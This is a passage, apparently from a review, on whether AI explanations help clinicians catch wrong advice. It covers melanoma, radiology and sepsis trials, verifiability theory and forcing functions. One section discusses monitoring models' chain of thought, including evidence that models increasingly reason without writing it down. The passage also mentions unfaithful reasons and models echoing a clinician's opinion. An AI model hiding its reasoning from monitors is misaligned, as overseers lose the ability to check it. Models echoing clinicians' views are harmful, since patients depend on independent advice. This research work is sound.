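Written reasons can still help a clinician find mistakes, because they often contain checkable statements about the patient. If the text gives the woman's lactate as 1.3, the nurse can see that the laboratory result is 3.1. If it discusses her fever at length but never mentions the operation, the nurse may suspect that the tool overlooked it. A list of weights would be less likely to reveal that. Readers can also open any sources the text cites, though they may seldom do so. Lack and colleagues cite a figure of under 1% for people who click through from Google's AI summaries to check them.

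These checks do not depend on the reasons being faithful. In Xu and colleagues' mountain sickness example, anyone who compared the model's text with the edited question would have noticed that the text was about the wrong condition. Xu and colleagues accept that reasons can help a reader audit an answer even if those reasons did not cause the answer. Researchers have tested with radiologists whether clinicians notice such mistakes in practice.

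The best evidence for reading a model's full reasoning comes from Linzmayer and Elhadad, who had a second language model read either the reasoning or the final response and judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the threshold so that the second model wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary answers. It caught 46% of the answers that a cue had corrupted when it read gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, and 78% once the researchers had described the typical signs. It never caught more than 32% from any model when it read only the final response. OpenAI likewise argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

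The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers worked out the typical signs from the same data they used for the test. Even at that rate, if misleading notes had corrupted 50 of 1,000 answers, the monitor would catch 39 of them and also wrongly flag about 48 sound answers. The flags could still help the hospital choose which answers a doctor should review, but only if the supplier provided the full reasoning.

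Full reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, are also better at reasoning without writing it down. A hospital that relies on reading the reasoning should therefore repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

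### Which claims the text can support

Written reasons can be evidence about whether a particular output is right, mostly through the facts they state. For example, if the reason given for a clinical alert misstates the patient's lactate, the nurse has a strong reason to distrust the alert, but a correct value adds little because the nurse can already see it in the chart.

A model's written reasons are poor evidence that it relies on medically sound features, although they appear to describe this. For example, a sentence about lactate does not show that lactate affected the answer. To support the claim that the model relies on such features, the supplier would need to run cue and editing tests on the product it is selling, using notes like those in a real hospital, and give the buyer the results. Passing these tests would still not prove that the reasons are complete, since researchers can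 only test for influences they think of.

The reasons a language model writes for a tool's output do not show how often the tool will be right in a particular hospital. Like other logs, a stored copy of those reasons can support the claim that someone followed a proper process. If the supplier keeps only a summary that another model wrote, an investigator should treat it as a record of what the nurse saw, not of how the tool reached its answer.

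## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. To find out whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement, researchers need to measure both the share of right advice that clinicians accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. A clinician could score perfectly on one of these measures by always accepting or always rejecting the advice, without supervising the AI well. Many studies report only average accuracy or how much clinicians trust the system, and both can rise while clinicians catch fewer errors.

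### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose dermatologists look at 1,000 pictures, each showing either a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, and an AI diagnoses 800 of them correctly. Without explanations, the dermatologists accept 85% of its right diagnoses and reject 60% of its wrong ones. Explanations make the AI more convincing whether it is right or wrong, so the dermatologists then accept 92% of the right diagnoses but reject only 35% of the wrong ones.

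| Out of 1,000 pictures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 680 | 736 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 200) | 120 | 70 |
| Correct diagnoses | 800 | 806 |

Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.6%, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but the dermatologists catch only 70 of the AI's errors instead of 120.

Average accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right about only 600 of the pictures, the same explanations would lower the dermatologists' accuracy from 75.0% to 69.2%. In this example, explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. Explanations that raised accuracy in a trial could therefore lower it at a hospital where the AI is right less often.

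### Trust rises more easily than accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study much like this example. In it, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed the same pictures three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone at first, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had detected, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the picture.

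The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw explanations. If explanations had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between 72.3% and 73.2% would arise about a third of the time (P = 0.34). With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

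The explanations showed clinicians whether the AI had found strong or only weak evidence, but the extra trust hardly varied with the strength of the evidence. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the evidence was strong and 6.96 when it was weak.

Chanda and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with 63.0% of its diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase could also be due to chance (P = 0.126), and the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11. The AI was right about 81% of the time, so the figures imply that clinicians accepted roughly 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. The best guess is therefore that explanations made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI in general, but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

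Confidence also rose more clearly than accuracy in a small study of insulin dosing. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight clinicians' dose choices for 40 patients compared with those of an expert panel. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

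The wider literature has the same gap. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies and counted how often the studies found that explanations had a positive effect on each directly measured outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
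| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for diagnostic decisions is probably too favorable, because in some of those studies the benefit credited to explanations includes the benefit of the AI itself. Jin and colleagues (2024), for example, asked 35 neurosurgeons to read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although they note that the heat map added no significant improvement. When the heat map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

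*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that its 121 participants detected far more infections with the AI (60% to 62%) than with a standard clinical rule (10%). The group that saw only figures on the AI's performance did about as well as the groups that saw feature weights or similar cases. The study therefore supports using the AI, but it does not support the idea that feature weights or examples caused the improvement, although its title is easy to misread that way.

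Clinicians' own reports don't reliably show whether explanations help them, either. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's outputs. In another, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's advice on breast cancer. The clinicians' trust did not change significantly, but their diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version. A hospital that surveyed only their trust would have missed the decline in accuracy.

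### When researchers make the AI wrong on purpose

The most direct way to test whether explanations protect clinicians is to give them advice that the researchers know is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states, published in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

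The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. All participants judged some patients without AI as a baseline, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model that was deliberately and systematically biased.

| Change in accuracy from baseline | Without explanations | With explanations |
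|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 percentage points | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points | Down 9.1 points |

With the biased model, participants were about 2 points more accurate when they had explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. But even a 7-point benefit would have left participants less accurate than they were without any AI.

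This result is more troubling because the explanations contained the evidence the clinicians needed. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is no reason to diagnose a lung or heart problem, so clinicians who understood the marking should have become much less confident in the prediction. Perhaps the participants, who were not specialists in reading X-rays, did not recognise what was marked. They may also have assumed that the features were relevant for a reason they could not see.

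Specialists have not always done better. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues report that heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so an unfaithful explanation method cannot have caused the failure.

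Bergomi and colleagues (2025), also in the review, tested explanations of an AI that predicted which patients needed hospital admission. Ten clinicians followed its predictions 86% of the time, and Ud Din and colleagues report that compliance was this high even in the misclassified cases the researchers had deliberately included. None of the explanation formats prevented this compliance, though the figure alone does not prove that explanations caused it.

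*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment unusually close to the invented hospital's situation. Doctors worked in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, patient data and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed the next hour's fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The AI's recommendations were safe in some cases and unsafe in others. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, so the explanations were unlikely to help them catch errors.

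### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give reasons that a doctor can read and dispute, so their explanations might help more than heat maps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist read the same 20 short cases with scans, taken from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and typed in a diagnosis for each.

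The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The model sometimes gave different diagnoses in different formats, so the groups did not receive equally good advice.

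| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges show how the figures varied depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Only the gain from the chain of thought was statistically significant.

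Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a bare answer, because radiologists followed about the same share of wrong advice in those two formats. The chain of thought seems to have helped mainly because the radiologists accepted more correct advice, and because the model was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

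It is debatable how much of the gain came from the reasoning. The chain of thought still outperformed the answer alone after the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But it had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The researchers point out that this second test excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. That is a fair objection, but those are also the cases where the groups received advice of different quality.

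The evidence on wrong advice is limited. The model gave only four wrong diagnoses in the chain-of-thought format, so the 30% comes from 23 radiologists reading four cases. Even when radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis, they may replace it with another wrong one.

The radiologists also probably didn't check the reasoning closely. When the model's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if its chain of thought was sound and 94.0% of the time if its chain of thought was faulty. They may have judged the diagnosis mainly against the scan and their own knowledge. That is good practice, but it would mean they needed the reasoning less than the study's conclusion suggests.

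The result for the list of five diagnoses is the most worrying, because doctors routinely use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so the reader stops considering other diagnoses. The radiologists did not notice a problem with the list and rated all three formats as similarly helpful.

### Trials in which explanations helped

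The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a second melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 pictures each and tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

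The researchers give several reasons why this study found a benefit when the earlier one did not. The AI was more accurate, and it showed only its most confident explanation instead of every feature it had detected. The dermatologists also had fewer other tasks, such as rating their trust. These reasons are plausible, and the second suggests that shorter explanations may work better.

But every dermatologist saw the pictures without explanations first and with explanations a few weeks later, so practice could account for some of the gain. Randomising the order would have controlled for this. Among the 25 dermatologists tested on site with a dedicated eye tracker, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the group was too small for the result to be significant.

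The study also gives no separate figure for how much wrong advice the dermatologists accepted, but the 753 readings that the researchers analysed for eye movements allow a rough estimate. The dermatologists disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. If their accuracy also rose by 2.8 points in these readings, they must have accepted about 17 more correct diagnoses and rejected three or four more wrong ones. The explanations would then have been useful mostly because they led dermatologists to accept good advice. That benefits patients, but a hospital that asks for explanations as a safeguard wants them to help clinicians reject wrong advice.

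Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a larger benefit when clinicians used explanations to check finished work. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in patients' overnight sleep recordings. An AI showed them either its marks alone or its marks with confidence levels and the signals that had influenced it. When the specialists used the AI to review marks they had already made, they performed about 30% better on individual events with this extra information than with the AI's marks alone.

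These results also call for caution because Kraft and colleagues scored some of them against the standard they had used to train the AI, so specialists could score higher by agreeing with it. The transparent version also displayed confidence scores, so the benefit may not have come from the reasons. It took longer to use, although seven of the eight specialists said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

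Two of the six imaging studies that directly tested safety had positive results, and both used explanations that made doctors compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 doctors similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later study (2025), they showed 10 doctors the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both studies are small, but a doctor who sees the evidence against a diagnosis has something specific to check, provided that checking does not take too long.

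### Why the results differ

The trials differ in how often the AI was wrong, so their results conflict less than they appear to. If explanations mostly make clinicians more willing to agree with the AI, they will help when it is usually right and have little benefit, or do some harm, when it is usually wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' trial fits this pattern fairly well, since clinicians with explanations gained the most from the standard model and still lost a lot with the biased one. Kraft and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations helped only when the AI was better than people working alone.

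Clinicians' expertise also matters, but its effect differs between studies. In Chanda and colleagues' first study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the researchers added explanations. The second study found no link with years of experience. In the insulin study, junior clinicians' accuracy improved significantly with the full system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed.

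These results may differ because an explanation's usefulness depends on whether the reader can understand and apply it. The melanoma explanations used specialist terms, such as "polymorphous vessels", which mean little to someone who seldom uses them. The insulin explanations referred to familiar things, such as blood glucose and earlier doses, and experts had corrected the method until its explanations made medical sense. Junior clinicians could follow these explanations and had more to learn from them.

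In 10 further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the reasons and their weights. The benefit of explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This is good evidence that explanations influence decisions and that bad ones can do damage, but weaker evidence of how much damage they do. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation might also have received a lower score.

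The type of explanation can influence how clinicians respond to AI advice without their noticing. Kraft and colleagues summarise a study of AI-assisted X-ray reading in which Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared local explanations, based on features of the patient's own X-ray, with global ones, based on typical examples. Radiologists who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, and were mostly unaware of the influence. Being more receptive helps when the advice is right, but it could make wrong advice harder to catch, and clinicians can't correct for an influence they are unaware of.

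The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial had the same model and the same cases, yet they followed more than twice as much wrong advice when it came as a list. A hospital should therefore be wary of a supplier that says "explanations improve accuracy" and cites a trial of a different format from the one it is selling.

### What researchers have not measured in live care

The quality of the evidence is poor. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 imaging studies as having a low risk of bias. Small samples partly explain these ratings. Thirty-three studies involved 10 or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues treated any study with fewer than 10 as high-risk, however good its design.

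Even the eight better studies provide little evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. Several measured satisfaction, perceived usefulness or understanding, and the largest used people without medical expertise. The review describes clinicians' diagnoses in three of the eight. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy among the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study, and they reduced it among the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study. In the third study, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 doctors in a working emergency department an AI with heat maps for diagnosing COVID-19 pneumonia. According to the review, the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

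Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. One was the study of emergency doctors. Of the other three, one did find an improvement. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported more accurate grading of narrowed neck arteries across three hospitals. These two studies involved different tools and tasks, so neither result should be treated as typical. Comparing an explained AI with no AI also cannot show how much the explanation contributed.

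Trials on written cases leave out much of what makes supervision hard. Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time for a case, and the dermatologists in both melanoma studies could pause and come back later. A nurse who is looking after several patients and answering the phone doesn't have that freedom. The melanoma studies also used equal numbers of cancers and moles, whereas most lesions a dermatologist sees in practice are plainly harmless.

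The difference is even greater for a sepsis alert. In the melanoma and radiology studies, the AI was right in most cases, so agreeing with it was usually right. At the Boston rates, only about 15% of the patients the invented hospital's tool flagged would have sepsis. As an illustration, suppose explanations affected nurses as they seem to have affected the clinicians in the first melanoma study, raising acceptance of correct alerts by 2 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5. Among the 1,405 flagged patients, the nurses would act on about four more who had sepsis and 60 more who did not.

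The hospital might reasonably accept that exchange if an alert only led to an examination, because untreated sepsis is far more dangerous than an unnecessary examination. The exchange would be less attractive if all 60 patients received antibiotics they didn't need. Average accuracy would not help the hospital decide, because it gives equal weight to a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm.

Ud Din and colleagues found almost no research on whether explanations improve patients' health. None of the 51 studies in their review followed clinicians long enough to show whether they get better at judging an AI, stop reading its explanations or lose the habit of thinking cases through for themselves. The review covers only imaging studies published up to November 2025, so it leaves out tools that work from vital signs and blood results.

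It is difficult to measure in live care whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. In a trial, the researchers know and can count how many errors each clinician accepts. On a ward, a nurse may dismiss an alert for a patient who turns out to have sepsis. If the nurse acts on the alert instead, the treatment that follows may make it hard to tell afterwards whether the patient ever had sepsis. The hospital's logs would record only whether the nurse acted on the alert.

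## What makes an explanation checkable

In the trials with clinicians, explanations sometimes helped people catch an AI's errors, but more often they did not. To account for this difference, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's answer is correct. They consider the explanation's faithfulness to the model much less important.

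### The argument, tried on four cases

Their argument has four steps:

1. An explanation improves decisions only if people can use it to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. To do that, they need some way of checking the answer itself.
3. The check has to take less effort than finding the answer without the explanation. Otherwise people will do the task themselves or simply trust the AI.
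4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which gives people no such check.

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path through a large maze is slow, but the reader can quickly check a drawn one by following it and looking for walls. This check can confirm that the maze has a way out but can't rule it out, because a line that runs through a wall shows only that this path fails. A small change to the question can also make the answer much harder to check. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, one drawn path hardly helps, because the reader still has to find paths to the other two.

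A cited guideline passage makes an AI recommendation fairly easy to check. Suppose software recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic because a patient's kidneys are failing, and quotes the hospital's guideline. A pharmacist can read the quotation, look up the kidney result and see whether the guidance applies to the patient. But the quotation doesn't rule out an exception elsewhere in the guideline. The pharmacist has to open the document to find out, and few people open the sources cited in AI search summaries.

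How well a reader can check a highlighted fracture depends on their skill. If the AI draws a box around a thin line on a wrist X-ray, a radiologist who had overlooked the line may recognise a break at once. A junior doctor who can't tell a fracture from normal anatomy gains much less from the box. If the AI reports no fracture, there is nothing to put a box around, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image.

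A list of feature weights is the least useful for checking an answer. The nurse can confirm that the woman's lactate is 3.1, but nothing she knows lets her conclude "this patient has sepsis" from "lactate, 18 points". Fok and Weld accept that such explanations sometimes reveal an obvious flaw, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. They think this seldom helps, because an AI's wrong answer can have a believable explanation. If the explanation is bad but the answer is right, the reader has to start again.

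Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They judged that it did in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on sepsis treatment, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations were verifiable, presumably knowing the results, and the five tasks with verifiable explanations all involved mazes or question answering.

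Guo and colleagues reject the second step, arguing that information can help without letting anyone verify the answer. For example, a warning that a model is often wrong may lead a doctor to rely more on what she can see for herself. Fok and Weld could reply that verification comes in degrees, which they already accept. But if anything that changes how likely an answer seems to be correct counts as partial verification, their theory is true by definition and predicts nothing. It works better as a rule of thumb for buyers, who can ask exactly what a nurse could check using the explanation.

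Nobody can verify some answers at the time they are given. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a lender who followed the same AI advice for both relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy by asking whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. This approach is fairer to an individual nurse, who may have two patients with identical charts and different outcomes. A hospital comparing two designs can still count accepted errors over many cases, since the bad luck should roughly even out.

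### The cost of checking

The third step concerns effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested it in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall.

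Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted paths made people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions only in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. They had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task and the risk of trusting the AI. In an easy maze, the highlight saves hardly any work. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, probably because following them was tedious. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, so people seem to check more when a correct answer earns them more.

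In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This is more encouraging about people's ability to use marked errors than about explanations, because a tool that could mark its own errors so reliably could correct them. A sepsis model can be wrong about a patient whose readings are all accurate and all worrying, in which case the nurse has no visible error to find in the explanation.

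### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

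Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
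| AI wrong: accepted its ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so participants must have made less use of the AI's good suggestions. Judging by the figures, the share of correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a short wait.

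Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that let staff choose the design they liked most would therefore probably get one that helps them less when the AI is wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

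A newer experiment on AI-generated text supports this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the AI's draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load, though participants thought it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Doing both exercises had no clear extra benefit and may have been worse.

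The evidence from clinicians is less direct. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany typically described forming their own view before consulting a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That may be true, but people are poor judges of whether something has persuaded them. Doctors should also keep their first view out of the prompt, because some models in Lopez and colleagues' study readily adopted a clinician's opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested nearly the opposite order, with an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and reported signs of over-reliance.

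### Reasons that staff read but may not check

Staff may leave an explanation unchecked even when they could check it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 employees of one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or assistant ward managers. Software suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with the suggestions alone and once with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

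On average, participants accepted 4.44 of the six suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them, and their confidence barely changed. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Yet participants could have checked the reasons against the plan, whose top row showed how many nurses were working each shift. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanation served as "a reassurance cue" and not as evidence to evaluate.

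That is a plausible reading, but the study is too small to settle it. Three of the 16 participants missed the explanations, and a modest effect on acceptance could easily go undetected in a sample this size. The researchers also didn't measure whether the suggestions were good. Staff who spent less time on the plan may have been working efficiently, if they used the reasons to decide which shifts to look at. The study does show that liking an explanation is different from acting on it, because most of those who engaged with the reasons described them as useful.

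### Four conditions at the point of care

Fok and Weld connect their theory to older research on when one member of a group can convince the others of a right answer. The group needs a common language and enough information. The others must be able to recognise a right answer when they see it, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. With a fixed explanation on a screen, most of that work passes to the reader. For a clinician, this suggests four conditions:

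1. She can get at the facts cited without going through the AI.
2. She understands the explanation and can judge whether the facts support the answer.
3. She has time to check, and checking saves her effort.
4. She can act if she disagrees.

The last condition goes beyond the group research. Participants in an experiment can always give a different answer, but a nurse may have to follow a protocol whatever she thinks.

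Suppliers can do the most about the first. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials, links its reasons to evidence in the chart and lists what remains unresolved. On 16 pairs of patients and trials, a clinician rated its decision support 4.94 on average, against 3.81 for a rival system. The design is sensible, but a high rating doesn't show that the clinician would catch more errors with it.

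The second condition is harder to meet, even with familiar-looking displays. Rollwagen and colleagues also showed staff members forecasts with a shaded band for uncertainty. When asked which day was most uncertain, participants often picked the day when the band was highest rather than widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it.

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but it is not enough to rely on. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, even though all of them had the image in front of them. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026)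 studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians and found that senior clinicians checked the tool's output more actively than junior ones. Confidence rose across the group, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

### The same alerts at 3 a.m. and a week later

Suppose the alert for the woman on the surgical ward fires at 3 a.m., and a doctor and the clinical safety officer review it the following week with the others.

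| Condition | Nurse at 3 a.m. | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | The chart, and a patient she can examine | The chart, later test results and the final diagnosis |
| Expertise | Can see that a patient is getting worse, but may not be able to tell sepsis from normal recovery | A doctor who treats sepsis, and someone who knows the software |
| Time | A few minutes, with other patients waiting | An hour or two set aside |
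| Power to act | Can call a doctor, and can dismiss the alert if the protocol allows | Can change the threshold or switch the tool off on a ward, but too late for these patients |

At 3 a.m., the feature weights fail mainly on the third condition. The nurse should examine the woman whatever the screen shows, so reading the weights adds to her work without replacing any of it. The FDA refuses to exempt time-critical tools because of a similar worry. The nurse can hardly commit to an answer first either, because the alert has already given her the AI's answer. The hospital could withhold only the reasons until she has recorded a fresh breathing rate and her own judgement. That might be worth trying, but it would add a step to every false alarm.

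She would gain more from a line about something she might have missed and can check, such as "breathing rate last recorded six hours ago". She can count the woman's breaths for a minute, and the result might change both the score and her assessment.

Explanations fit the weekly review much better. If the hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, it would flag about 27 a week at the Boston rates, and about four of them would have sepsis. Over a few months, the reviewers might notice that lactate contributes most of the points in false alarms after surgery. They could then test a higher threshold for surgical wards and count how many real cases it would miss. Faithfulness matters again, because unfaithful weights could lead the reviewers to fix the wrong thing. Fok and Weld give faithfulness little importance in a single decision, but they also think explanations may be better suited to debugging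 and audit.

Committing first is also practical in a review, because the doctor can judge each patient from what the chart contained at the time of the alert, before seeing the score, the reasons or the outcome. Almost any reason will look sound to a doctor who already knows that the patient had sepsis. The reviewers also need to find the patients whom the tool misses, about two a week, and to do that they have to start from the hospital's records of who was treated for sepsis.

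## Supplier documents at procurement

A procurement panel has to decide whether to buy a tool before any nurse sees its alerts, and the panel has no patient to examine. It works mainly from suppliers' answers to its questions and their test reports, and perhaps a model card and some sample screens with explanations. How much the panel can learn depends on what it asks for and how much freedom the supplier has in answering.

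### Reasons and test results in buyers' guides

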